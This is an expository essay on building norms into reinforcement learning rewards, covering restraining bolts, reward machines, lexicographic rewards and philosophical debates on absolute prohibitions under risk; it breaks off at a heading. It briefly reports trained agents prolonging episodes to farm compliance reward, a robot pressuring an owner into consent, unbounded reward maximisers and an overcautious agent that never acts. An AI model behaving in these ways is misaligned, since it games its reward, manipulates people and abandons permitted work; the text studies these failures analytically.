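The leave machine assumes that the designer can program the agent and its reward together, but the body that sets the rules may have no access to the agent's internals. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) designed a method for this situation and named it after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

A restraining bolt has its own sensors, which may detect things the agent cannot. The authority writes its rules in a temporal logic for finite sequences of events, and a standard translation turns each formula into an automaton. The bolt runs the automata on its sensor readings. It gives the agent an extra reward when a formula holds, and it also sends the agent the current state of each automaton. Without the states, the agent couldn't act differently at different stages of a rule.

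In one example, a robot serving at a party must give each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The robot cannot recognise people or remember whom it has served, but the bolt can. With two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute of simulated training. In the video game Breakout, two different agents learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right with the same bolt. One could fire at the bricks and learned within 5 minutes, while the other could only bounce the ball and was given an hour. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that training always found a policy that followed the specification. The results show that agents can learn such rules, but not how often training would fail under a tighter limit.

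Their main theorem states that the agent can learn an optimal policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on its own state and the states of the automata. The proof needs an assumption missing from the theorem, that the bolt's current sensor readings add no information to those states about what will happen next. Suppose the bolt's camera shows whether the owner's car is in the drive, while the robot learns only that she has not yet given permission. Whether it is worth ringing the bell depends on the car. A robot that remembers two unanswered rings would give up and take the road, but one that acts only on its own state and the automaton's cannot tell the third ring from the first. For the theorem to hold, the designer has to include more of what the bolt detects in the agent's state.

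De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent will obey during or after training, because the authority may write any rule, including one the agent cannot follow. To check that a trained policy obeys the rule, the designer needs a model of how the agent's actions affect the events that the bolt detects.

### Why rewarding compliance goes wrong

The original restraining bolt rewards the agent for complying with a norm. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that this causes problems with conditional norms. An agent complies with "if the owner refuses, stay out" whenever the owner has not refused, so it collects the reward even when the norm requires nothing of it. In their experiments, agents prolonged their runs to collect more of this reward and got stuck in cycles.

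They illustrate the problem with a merchant who gathers resources and sells them at a market. A norm forbids cutting wood, and the bolt gives a reward of r for each step of compliance. With γ = 0.9, the merchant prefers leaving the wood to taking it only if r is above 103.1. But bandits can hold the merchant for up to fifteen steps, and it prefers finishing the journey to loitering among them only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r produces both preferences.

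This calculation assumes that a breach forfeits only one reward for cutting wood. Under the formula as written, which requires that the merchant *never* cut wood, a breach would forfeit every later reward as well, and any r between about 22.0 and 60.0 would work. But if the merchant can loiter indefinitely, r must also be below 21.6, so no value works.

A reward of r for every compliant step is equivalent to a fixed reward of r per step and a penalty of r per breach. The fixed reward makes no difference unless the agent can affect the episode's length, in which case it gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode. Neufeld and colleagues therefore keep only the penalty. They model this on the logician Alan Ross Anderson's 1958 proposal to analyse obligation in terms of a sanction that necessarily follows a violation.

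They test the new version in a larger merchant game, with 5,000 training episodes for each set of norms. One norm requires the merchant to reach the market before sunset or lose 50. The trained merchant takes a shorter, less profitable route to arrive in time. A promise to deliver a parcel by noon has the same form, and its automaton only has to record whether the promise is outstanding, kept or broken.

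Permissions work as exceptions. One formula applies a penalty of 100 for cutting wood, and a second adds a reward of 100 if the merchant has no wood yet. The trained merchant cuts wood exactly once. The two amounts have to match, since a reward larger than the penalty would turn the permission into an incentive.

### Duties that arise after a breach

Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only to an agent that has already done wrong. For example, if the courier robot has driven through a flower bed, it ought to tell the owner. These duties cause trouble for a designer who puts all the rules into one formula. The formula "Never enter the garden, and if you enter it, tell the owner" becomes false as soon as the robot enters, and telling the owner cannot make it true again. A reward for satisfying the whole formula therefore gives the robot no reason to tell her.

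Neufeld and colleagues give each duty its own automaton and penalty. In their test, the merchant should avoid dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5 for entering one. If bandits attack, it should hand over its goods instead of fighting, with a penalty of 120 for failing. The map forces the merchant through one dangerous area and lets it choose whether to enter a second. The trained merchant gave up its goods in the first area and avoided the second, although the route through it had more resources.

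This depended on Neufeld and colleagues resetting the automaton after each breach, so that every new breach brought a new penalty. A formula such as "the merchant has at some time entered a dangerous area" stays true once it becomes true. Without the reset, the merchant would have entered the second area too, because after the first breach it would have faced the same punishment either way. A designer who wants a side constraint to bind an agent that has already broken it also needs the reset.

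Contrary-to-duty obligations also bear on whether a reward should rank forbidden policies. A side constraint alone gives no reason to prefer one forbidden policy to another, but a duty to own up does, because trespassing and telling the owner is better than trespassing and driving on. A scalar reward with a penalty of M for trespassing and m for keeping quiet about it reproduces this ranking. But it also ranks two confessed trespasses against a single concealed one, a comparison the norms themselves don't settle. The two confessed trespasses rank better if M is smaller than m and worse if M is larger.

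Neufeld and colleagues found their penalties by trial and error. They propose using multi-objective methods like those of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to calculate the smallest sufficient penalties in future.

### How quickly the state grows

Each norm multiplies the number of states. If twenty owners can each give or refuse permission, the courier's state needs twenty extra bits, which makes the state space about a million times larger. De Giacomo and colleagues also point out that the number of automaton states can grow doubly exponentially with the length of a formula. Most real rules are short and concern separate matters, and a neural network can often treat twenty similar gardens alike, so the growth is less serious than in the worst case, but it is still a reason to record only the history the norms depend on.

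Designers sometimes avoid the problem by giving the agent a neural network with a memory and letting it learn what to remember. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, show how this can fail. Their agents had to cross a grid along an invisible path, and each wrong step sent them back to the start, so they had to remember where the path was. With a reward only for success, five kinds of memory network succeeded in 14 to 20 per cent of trials. An extra reward for each step forward along the path raised this to between 26 and 75 per cent. A penalty of less than a hundredth of the final reward for each wrong step reduced it to zero for all five, even though the penalty left the best policy unchanged. The agents stopped making the mistakes from which they would have learned what to remember. (A bonus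 for visiting new places fixed this.)

A courier that loses reward whenever it trespasses could fail in the same way, because it could stop entering gardens before it learns that the owner's answer matters. Including that answer in the state is safer.

### Rules without a deadline

Restraining bolts use a logic for finite sequences, so every episode must end. But some rules, such as "never trespass", have no end date. If the robot can always comply, a discounted penalty expresses such a rule exactly. If every course of action carries some risk of trespassing, a designer may want the robot to maximise the probability that it never trespasses, and no fixed discounted reward achieves this in every environment.

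A two-state machine can track whether the robot has trespassed yet. Suppose one route carries a 1 per cent risk of trespass at the first step and is safe from then on, while another is safe for n steps and then ends in certain trespass. The first route is far better by the designer's standard. Let D be the return the robot loses if it trespasses immediately. The first route then loses 0.01D on average, and the second loses γⁿD. With γ = 0.99, the second loses less once n reaches 459. A larger penalty doesn't help because it scales both losses equally. Raising γ to 0.999 only moves the threshold to 4,603 steps.

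Without discounting, the problem disappears but learning becomes harder. If the machine deducts 1 for the first trespass and nothing afterwards, the expected total loss is exactly the probability of ever trespassing. But suppose a robot can take either of two roads, one perfectly safe and one with a tiny chance ε of a trespass each day. If it stays on the second road forever, it is certain to trespass. Yet for any number of trials fixed in advance, ε can be so small that the two roads will almost certainly look identical. No learner can therefore guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a set number of trials unless it knows more about the environment, such as a lower limit on ε. A rule with a deadline avoids both problems, because a small enough ε then makes little difference to the probability of keeping the rule.

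### Who detects the events

All these methods take the events as given. The leave machine depends on a device that correctly decides whether the owner has given leave. If she says "I suppose so", or her teenage son waves the robot through, someone has to decide whether that counts. The bit also doesn't record how the robot obtained her consent. A robot that earns 4 more for every crossing has a reason to ring the bell until she gives in, and the machine then moves to "leave" just as it would if she had agreed willingly.

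Legal systems have rules for what counts as what, which logicians call constitutive norms. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used them in a version of the game Pac-Man, where one norm requires Pac-Man to be benevolent and others define what benevolence involves. For each state and action, a theorem prover checks whether the norms forbid the action, and the agent receives a penalty if they do. The trained agents learned not to eat ghosts, although eating them earns points. This method handles definitions and exceptions better than temporal logic, but Neufeld and colleagues later wrote that it requires a lot of computation and does not cover norms about time. It also needs a labelling function to provide the basic facts.

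Some researchers try to learn the automaton from data. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) addresses the case where nobody supplies the event labels. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that can detect individual events but doesn't know which sequence of them matters. In the paper's example, a patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, and then tend to improve. The agent represents its hypothesis about the sequence as an automaton and revises it whenever an episode contradicts it. It found the correct sequence and did as well as an agent that knew the sequence from the start, whereas a standard learner without memory failed to trigger the improvement in 58 per cent of the final episodes.

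Their method requires the designer to specify signs that can occur only before the change or only after it. For the courier, an owner's angry shout might be such a sign, if owners shout only at robots that lack permission. But a robot would have to trespass to learn the meaning of consent this way.

### Language models

When a language model writes a reply, its state is the entire text so far, and each action adds a piece to that text. The state therefore includes everything that happened in the conversation, as long as the text still fits in the model's input. Rules against repeating what the user said in confidence, or about taking turns or keeping an earlier promise, are bans on actions in certain states. But the text may not show whether something happened outside the conversation. If a user writes that the account's owner has agreed to let the assistant read her mail, the text is the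 same whether or not she agreed.

Even if the state records the relevant history, the reward may not reflect all of it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of replies to give each reply a single score. The model first reduces the prompt and the reply to a list of features. Two replies with the same features get the same score, even if one respects a refusal earlier in the conversation and the other ignores it.

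Richer features avoid this, but Dong and colleagues prove that such features can also expose disagreements that no score can reproduce. In their example, people prefer the first of three replies to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because the score differences around this circle must add up to zero. In experiments on three sets of real preferences, a moderately detailed list of features often predicted people's choices best.

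## The reply that rewards should be ranked by priority

A scalar reward still trades trespasses off against earnings when memory is added to the state. The courier earns 6 on the main road and 5 on the back road. If every policy that ever risks taking the fence path must rank below both, no scalar reward gives the right ranking, however much the courier remembers. Some researchers therefore give the agent a vector of rewards, for example one entry for trespasses and one for earnings, and compare policies on earnings only when they tie on trespasses.

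### One reward or several

The best-known dispute about scalar and vector rewards began with *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that an agent's intelligence and its associated abilities can be explained as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals, so a simple reward in a rich environment can require many abilities. This claim differs from the reward hypothesis, which is about what goals rewards can represent. But Silver and colleagues also hold that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as risk-averse and risk-seeking attitudes. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case, and expect solutions to that case not to generalise.

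Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that scalar rewards are a special case of vector rewards. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors also handles scalars, but not the reverse. They add that a weighted sum cannot select every sensible compromise. Suppose the robot can also take a lane that earns 7.5 and leads to a stumble on 5 per cent of deliveries. The fence path earns 10 and leads to a stumble on 10 per cent, and the road earns 6 and leads to none. With a penalty of λ per stumble, the lane beats the road only if λ is below 30, and it beats the fence path only if λ is above 50. No penalty meets both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects the lane, even though it is the best single route for a designer who tolerates stumbles on 5 per cent of deliveries.

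This limitation matters less if the robot may randomise. If it tosses a coin to choose between the road and the fence path, it earns 8 and stumbles as often as it would on the lane. Strict priority is a more serious case because no scalar reward can express the right ranking, even if the robot may randomise. Vamplew and colleagues cite it as their main example of a goal that scalar rewards can't capture.

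They also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, but it has produced animals with separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, which work on different timescales. This fits both views, since a single criterion gave rise to several internal ones. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on one reward might develop its own internal rewards, but they think it more practical for designers to build in several from the start.

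Their practical argument is stronger. A robot with one reward can explain a stumble only by reporting that the fence path had the highest expected return. A robot that tracks trespasses and earnings separately can report that it accepted a 10 per cent risk for a gain of 4, and its owner can then change the trade-off. Such a robot can also recognise an unfamiliar trade-off and ask a person. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never weighed an animal's safety against production. If the system cannot reach anyone responsible, it may try to shut down safely.

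Vamplew and colleagues argue that maximising a single reward without limit is dangerous. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles that learns to quarry, to persuade people to help and to found a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. But a second reward helps only if it covers the relevant harm. A pebble collector with a separate reward for not trespassing could still take every pebble on a public beach.

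### Where priority stands among other objectives

To rank policies by a vector of rewards, the designer needs a rule for comparing vectors. Besides constraints and strict priority, Skalse and Abate consider ranking policies by their worst entry and ranking them by how many entries reach a threshold. If each garden owner has one entry, the first rule ranks the courier's policies by how the worst-off owner fares, so gains to the others cannot make up for her loss. Except in degenerate cases, no Markov reward reproduces either rule.

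In Subramani and colleagues' comparison of 17 formalisms, constraints and priorities fail to fit a scalar reward for different reasons. Under the 5 per cent cap, a designer can rank policies correctly by giving each one a single number: its average earnings if it is within the cap, and the negative of its stumble rate if it is over. But this number is not an expected reward, because the cap applies to an average over possible trajectories. Subramani and colleagues prove that for some thresholds of this kind, no way of scoring individual trajectories and averaging the scores gives the same ranking, even if the scores depend on the whole history.

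Strict priority is harder to capture. Subramani and colleagues show that some priority rankings, including the courier's, do not correspond to any assignment of real numbers to policies. Consider two policies that take the fence path with the same probability q, where q is below 1. Otherwise, the first takes the main road and the second takes the back road. The first must score higher, which leaves a gap between their scores. The gaps for different values of q cannot overlap, because every policy with a smaller q ranks above every policy with a larger one. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no assignment of scores can provide a gap for every q.

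The argument works only if the robot can choose among infinitely many probabilities. A real computer stores only finitely many, so some list of scores would reproduce the ranking on any real robot, much as a large enough penalty reproduces a priority ranking of finitely many deterministic policies. The result matters more for designers who hope a reward machine will help. Subramani and colleagues point out that under a reward machine, a small change in a policy can change its score only slightly. But under strict priority, a policy with any chance of taking the fence path, however small, ranks below taking the back road.

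Vectors can also become unwieldy. To express every objective that depends on a policy's expected visits, Subramani and colleagues need a separate reward function for each combination of state, action and next state. With 100 states and 4 actions, that makes 40,000. A vector that covers only safety and earnings needs just two entries.

### Expected utility without continuity

Strict priority satisfies independence, which the 5 per cent cap violates, but unlike the cap it has no numerical score. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from preferences that satisfy independence but have no numerical score, and relies on Hausner's theorem about what remains of expected utility theory without the continuity axiom.

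By the theorem, preferences over gambles on a finite set of outcomes satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if a vector of utilities represents them. A gamble's vector is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' vectors. Of two gambles, the preferred one has the higher utility in the first entry where their vectors differ. If continuity also holds, a single entry is enough. So for someone who accepts the other three axioms, a priority ranking is the only alternative to a scalar.

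The vectors are not unique, because the designer can add any multiple of a higher-priority entry to a lower one without changing the ranking. For example, the designer can add 1,000 times the safety entry to the courier's earnings. Earnings matter only when two options have equal safety entries, and then both receive the same addition.

To apply the theorem to sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, which requires that past events not affect the comparison of possible futures. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

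u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Here r(e) is a vector of rewards. The matrix Γ(e) takes the place of the discount factor, and its entries above the diagonal are zero, so that earnings never influence the safety entry. (They state that a finite number of entries is always enough, which is too strong when there are infinitely many possible sequences, but this does not affect the two-entry case below.)

Hausner's theorem does not specify how many entries the vector has or what they stand for. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore propose a further axiom, Safety First. It says that there is an outcome † so bad that, for any safe gambles p and q and any ε above 0,

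ε† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q,

where ≺ means "is worse than". If † is a trespass, then a record day's earnings with a one-in-a-billion chance of trespass is worse than the poorest safe day. Continuity still holds among safe gambles. Under these assumptions, a trespass has the utility (−1, 0) and a safe outcome has the utility (0, u′), where u′ is an ordinary scalar utility. Averaging gives a gamble the utility

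(P(safe) − 1, P(safe) × expected u′ given safety).

The robot therefore compares policies by their probability of safety, and then by how well they do if all goes safely. (Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second entry as the expected utility given safety, leaving out the factor P(safe). The factor makes no difference to the ranking, because the robot looks at the second entry only when P(safe) is equal.)

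For sequences, as long as the present event neither ends the episode nor is itself a trespass, the rule becomes

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)).

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability of staying safe from now on. The reward for the present delivery is multiplied by this probability because a later trespass cancels everything the robot has earned so far.

This rule is very strict, but it is not quite a side constraint. All trespasses are equally bad under it, and nothing after the first one matters. If the robot will wander into five gardens next week unless it crosses one today to fetch a map update, it is certain to trespass either way, so it is indifferent between one crossing and five. A designer could instead make the expected number of trespasses the first entry, but the robot would then cross today, which Nozick's constraint forbids. A goal of reducing violations, even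 with absolute priority, is not a limit on what the agent itself may do.

### A four-step example

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their rule with an agent that has four steps left. Each time it leaves a green, red or blue place, something unsafe happens with probability 0.1. Grey places are safe and give a reward. From the green place, the best policy is to go left, which is safer, and give up a high reward on the right. From the red place, both directions are equally safe, so the best policy is to go right for the higher reward.

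A courier on a single street can face the same choices. Suppose the street has, from left to right, a yard, a green gate, a red gate, a blue gate and a market. Each step in the yard earns 1 and each step in the market earns 10, and both places are safe. Each time the courier leaves a gate, there is a 0.1 probability of trespass.

If the robot starts at the red gate and goes right, it leaves two gates and then spends two steps in the market. With two steps left, the market is worth (0, 20). Working backwards, the blue gate is worth

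0.9 × (0, 20) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (−0.1, 18),

and going right from the red gate is worth

0.9 × (−0.1, 18) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (−0.19, 16.2).

If the robot goes left, it also leaves two gates, but it then spends its last two steps in the yard, which gives (−0.19, 1.62). The first entries tie, so the second entries determine the choice, and the robot goes right.

If the robot goes left from the green gate, it leaves one gate and then gets a reward of 3 in the yard, for a utility of (−0.1, 2.7). If it goes right, it leaves all three gates and then gets a reward of 10 in the market, for a utility of (−0.271, 7.29). The robot goes left because −0.1 is greater than −0.271, and it would still go left if the market reward were a million.

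A scalar reward with a trespass penalty above about 27 would lead to the same two choices here, because the extra risk of 0.171 would outweigh the extra 4.59 in earnings. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that simpler scalar rewards may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. Ranking the rewards by priority has the advantage that the designer doesn't need to know what the market pays.

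### One policy for every starting point

The best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise, and it may depend on where the agent is likely to start. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that strict priority avoids both problems. In every finite environment with suitable discounting, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. They conclude that this property of MDPs does not depend on continuity. They argue that constrained MDPs lack it because such MDPs violate independence as well as continuity.

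Their proof assumes that every entry of the utility is discounted, but the probability of safety in their two-part rule is not. The result still extends to that rule as long as earnings are discounted. In each state, the designer keeps only the actions that preserve the highest achievable probability of safety. Any policy that uses only these actions is as safe as possible, and finding the most profitable such policy means solving an ordinary MDP.

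Under the 5 per cent cap, harmless days in the town centre let the courier robot take more risks at the fence, which is morally odd. Strict priority removes this oddity, because the householder beside the fence gets the same protection whatever the robot does elsewhere.

Strict priority also works better than a cap of zero when every policy carries some risk. No policy then meets the cap, but strict priority still selects the least risky one. When risk-free policies exist, both methods select the one with the highest reward.

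### Learning with priorities

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) introduced two families of algorithms for learning from rewards ranked by priority. One estimates the value of each action, and the other adjusts the policy directly. They proved that both converge to lexicographically optimal policies, and compared them with other constrained methods for imposing safety constraints. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies a hierarchy of safety and reward to offline learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data. A courier trained this way could learn about trespass without having to trespass during training.

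Convergence is a claim about the long run, and a learner with limited data faces a problem specific to ranked rewards. Suppose the main road and the back road have exactly the same skid rate, 1 per cent, and the robot has records of 1,000 trips on each. There is only about a 9 per cent chance that the records show the same number of skids. Otherwise, the robot treats one road as safer and ignores earnings. About 45 per cent of the time, it will choose the back road for no good reason. More data shrinks the estimated difference in skid rates but makes an exact tie even less likely.

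A learner therefore needs some tolerance within which it treats two estimates as equal. Shakerinava and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm by Wray and colleagues (2015) converges if each objective allows some slack. Shakerinava and colleagues propose no new algorithm and describe lexicographic optimisation as still challenging.

### A robot that never leaves the depot

The main objection to strict priority is that the task reward counts only in exact ties, which hardly ever occur. This would be a problem even if the robot knew every probability exactly. If the road were perfectly safe, the robot would refuse the fence path whether the risk was one in ten or one in a billion. But the robot can also skid off the road through a hedge. If staying in the depot is safer, it will never make a delivery. If the designer forces it to go out, it will take the road with the lowest risk of a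 skid, even if the difference is one in a billion and the other road offers a hundred times the task reward. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where one cannot trade the objectives off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

Philosophers have raised the same objection to absolute moral prohibitions. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a skier who is about to kill several people by setting off an avalanche. Someone can save them only by shooting the skier, but does not know whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If killing the skier is absolutely wrong when the threat is unintentional, an absolutist has to explain what to do when there is only some probability that the threat is unintentional.

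Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory on which some reason outweighs any amount of some good. He argues that such a theory can respond to a risk of violating the higher-priority reason in three ways, all of them bad.

The first response is to rule out any act whose probability p of breaking a promise is above 0. Almost every act might break a promise that the agent has forgotten, so if promises bind absolutely, almost every act is wrong. A priority ranking is slightly more helpful because it identifies the least risky act, but for the courier that act is still staying in the depot.

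The second is to apply the prohibition only when p is 1. The courier could then cross a garden for a large enough reward whenever there was a one-in-a-million chance that its map was wrong and the garden was a public path. Since almost nothing is certain, the prohibition would almost never apply.

The third option is to set a risk threshold t above which no benefit can justify the act. Below t, a large enough benefit can. This is the most natural view, but Jackson and Smith, followed by Huemer, object that it goes wrong when an agent combines several risks.

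Suppose t is 5 per cent, and the courier has two profitable deliveries, each with a 4 per cent risk of trespass in a different garden. Each is permissible whether or not the courier makes the other. But the chance of at least one trespass is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8 per cent, so making both is forbidden. This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The two deliveries do not interact, so they meet the "whether or not" condition. That condition excludes cases such as a bomb that is defused by cutting either of two wires but explodes if both are cut.

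### Thresholds for one act, for many, and for each person

A defender of thresholds can judge each action separately and accept the resulting total risk. The courier may then make both deliveries. But a scalar reward can express a limit on the risk of each action, so this defense of absolute prohibitions also removes the need for a vector reward.

A rule that forbids only acts above a set level of risk has two problems. Small risks still add up over many deliveries, as they do under a fixed penalty. The rule also depends on what counts as one act, which the designer decides in an MDP. A delivery past a garden with an 8 per cent risk is forbidden if the designer models it as one step, but allowed if the designer divides it into four steps of about 2 per cent each.

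Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) discusses a view similar to the threshold view, in which agents ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities. Absolutist theories can then give enough guidance under risk. If the courier ignores every risk below one in 10,000, it can leave the depot despite a skid risk of one in 100,000. It then chooses between the roads by their earnings, and it still refuses the fence path. This fits common sense better than strict priority does. Over 100,000 deliveries, however, the robot ignores the skid risk every time, even though the chance of at least one skid is about 63 per cent.

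One could instead apply the threshold to the total risk of everything the agent does. After one delivery with a 4 per cent risk, the courier would have about 1 per cent left of its 5 per cent limit, and would have to avoid the fence path for the rest of its working life. Its owner could get round this by buying a new robot, which would start with the full 5 per cent. If the limit covered the whole fleet, one robot's delivery would stop all the others from using the path.

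Huemer makes this objection with criminal trials. Suppose the threshold t is 5 per cent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. A million such convictions would still punish about 50 innocent people, so a limit on the total risk would forbid the whole system. If each juror had a separate limit instead, two jurors hearing the same case might need different standards of proof because of the juries they had sat on before.

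The threshold could also apply to each potential victim. The courier may then make both 4 per cent deliveries, because neither garden owner faces a risk above 5 per cent. This seems closer to Nozick's concern with separate persons, and it allows criminal trials, since each defendant's risk is small. (Two deliveries past the *same* garden still raise the original problem.)

Huemer replies that such a rule permits harm that is certain to occur, as long as the victims are chosen at random. He describes a soldier with a 10 per cent limit who can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities picked by a computer. The rule forbids the shot but allows the destruction of a city of a million people, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10 per cent. In the courier's case, the rule would forbid a 5.1 per cent risk to one garden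 but let the robot pick one of 25 gardens by lot and drive straight through it. This objection seems to rule out using a limit per person as the only rule. A designer could add a ban on deliberate crossings, but much of the protection would then come from the ban rather than the limit.

### Choosing to trespass and risking it

Such a ban suggests a different reply, which limits the absolute prohibition to what an agent does intentionally. According to the doctrine of double effect, it may be absolutely wrong to harm an innocent person intentionally, but not always wrong to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The courier's designer could count only deliberate crossings in the first entry of the reward vector, and count skids and stumbles elsewhere with a finite weight.

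This answers much of the objection about the depot. Many policies contain no deliberate crossings, so they tie exactly at zero and can be ranked by earnings. Strict priority therefore works well for bans on chosen actions. A large enough penalty does too, but with strict priority the designer doesn't have to recalculate a penalty when the task reward changes.

Huemer points out that risk still arises in another form, because an agent can be sure of its intention but unsure whether the person it harms is innocent. The courier robot can be unsure about consent. Suppose it is 97 per cent sure that the owner has given permission, because she said something like "fine" over a noisy intercom. If it drives in, it crosses intentionally, with a 3 per cent chance of trespassing. The designer again has to choose whether the robot should refuse at any doubt, only when it is certain that it would be trespassing,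 or when the probability of trespass passes a threshold. Refusing at any doubt is less absurd here than in the case of skids, because the robot can ask again or take the road.

### Slack in the ordering

Engineers usually soften strict priority by allowing some slack. The robot finds the lowest achievable risk, keeps every policy whose risk is within a set margin of it, and chooses the most profitable one. If the road is risk-free, the fence path has a 10 per cent risk, and the margin is 5 percentage points, then the best policy takes the fence path half the time. The margin here has the same effect as the 5 per cent cap and violates independence in the same way. Its one advantage over the cap is that some policy always meets the limit, because the designer measures the limit from the safest available policy.

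The robot should measure the margin from the safest option, not between each pair of options, because pairwise margins can make its preferences circular. Suppose three routes have risks of 0, 4 and 8 per cent and earnings of 6, 8 and 10. If the robot treats any two risks within 5 points of each other as equal, it prefers the second route to the first and the third to the second, because each earns more. But it prefers the first to the third, because the third is 8 points riskier.

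Measuring from the safest option avoids the circle but has a strange effect. If the robot must choose one of the three routes, it takes the second, since the third is more than 5 points above the safest. If roadworks then close the first route, which the robot was not using, the second becomes the safest, the third falls within the margin, and the robot switches to the third, accepting twice the risk.

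### Putting a price on the risk

Huemer recommends giving up absolute priority. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with a finite weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight pW. Respect for rights can still be very important and give way only in extreme circumstances. Separate risks then combine without paradox, because two deliveries that are each worth their risk are also worth it together. For the courier, Huemer's proposal is the same as a fixed penalty for each stumble, so on this view the scalar reward was already correct.

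An absolutist may be able to accept finite weights if the benefits are limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a view on which the value of an act's consequences can make a difference of at most b, and violating an absolute constraint is worse than b. No benefit then justifies a certain violation, but a large benefit can justify a small risk of one. Discounting already limits the courier's earnings in this way. With γ = 0.95, they can differ by at most 80, so the courier never accepts a risk of trespass above 5 per cent if the penalty is 1,600. For a gain of 4, it accepts a risk of at most 0.25 per cent.

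The encyclopedia also gives a reason why deontologists might reject any approach based on expected utility. If someone recklessly endangers another person and, by luck, no harm results, a deontologist may think that they still violated the other person's rights. But in orthodox expected utility theory, the value of an outcome does not depend on how likely the other outcomes were. If the reward penalises only stumbles, a robot that walks along the fence without stumbling is not penalised for the risk it took. This is less of a problem for a Markov reward than for the general theory, because the reward can depend on the action. The designer can penalise the robot for taking the fence path at all, and penalise it more where the path is riskier.

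*Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Bjorndahl, London and Zollman, 2017) starts from Kant's distinction between things, which have a price, and persons, who have a dignity, which has no equivalent. The paper treats respect for this distinction as an important moral requirement and offers a representation theorem for choices under uncertainty. Representation theorems show that a formula can reproduce a set of judgements if they meet certain conditions, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does for expected utility. They can show that someone's judgements about risk are consistent, but they do not determine how much risk is acceptable.

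Even in the courier example, the designer's judgements can be hard to reconcile. Suppose the designer holds that no earnings could justify a trespass that is sure to happen, but accepts a 1 per cent risk of one for a gain of 4. If independence holds, accepting that risk means that a trespass is no worse than a loss of about 400, so a larger gain would justify driving straight through the garden. To keep both judgements, the designer must either deny that the robot could ever gain so much or give up independence. Ignoring small risks also means giving up independence, because a risk that the robot may ignore on one delivery becomes too large to ignore over a hundred.

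## Whether a ranking of outcomes can capture a duty

A designer who penalises the courier for driving into a garden, whether or not it damages anything, treats the trespass itself as part of the outcome. Some philosophers think any plausible moral theory, including deontology, can be restated in this way as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. Critics reply that some theories cannot be expressed as a ranking of outcomes, and that even a ranking that gives the right verdict in every case can leave out why trespassing is wrong.

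### Dreier's recipe

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* defines act-consequentialism as the view that an act is ultimately right because no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. This definition does not specify how to rank outcomes. Utilitarians rank them by total happiness, but other consequentialists may also count broken promises or violated rights as bad in themselves.

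In 1993, the philosopher James Dreier proposed that we take whatever features of an act a theory treats as morally relevant and "build them into the consequences" (quoted in Brown 2011, *Consequentialize This*). If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If it forbids this absolutely, the badness of a broken promise takes strict priority over everything else. Dreier wanted to help defenders of common-sense morality, who otherwise seem to hold that we must sometimes do less good than we could. His later Extensional Equivalence Thesis, quoted in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, is that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about the status of every act.

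Even if the thesis is true, it does not show that a Markov reward can express every plausible moral view. Dreier's recipe ranks whole courses of events, and the ranking need not be a sum of rewards for single steps. For example, a designer can easily consequentialise the rule about crossing both gardens or neither by ranking days on which the robot follows it above all other days. But no Markov reward captures that rule unless the state records the first crossing. The recipe for absolute prohibitions relies on strict priority, which no scalar reward reproduces exactly.

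### Whose trespass counts

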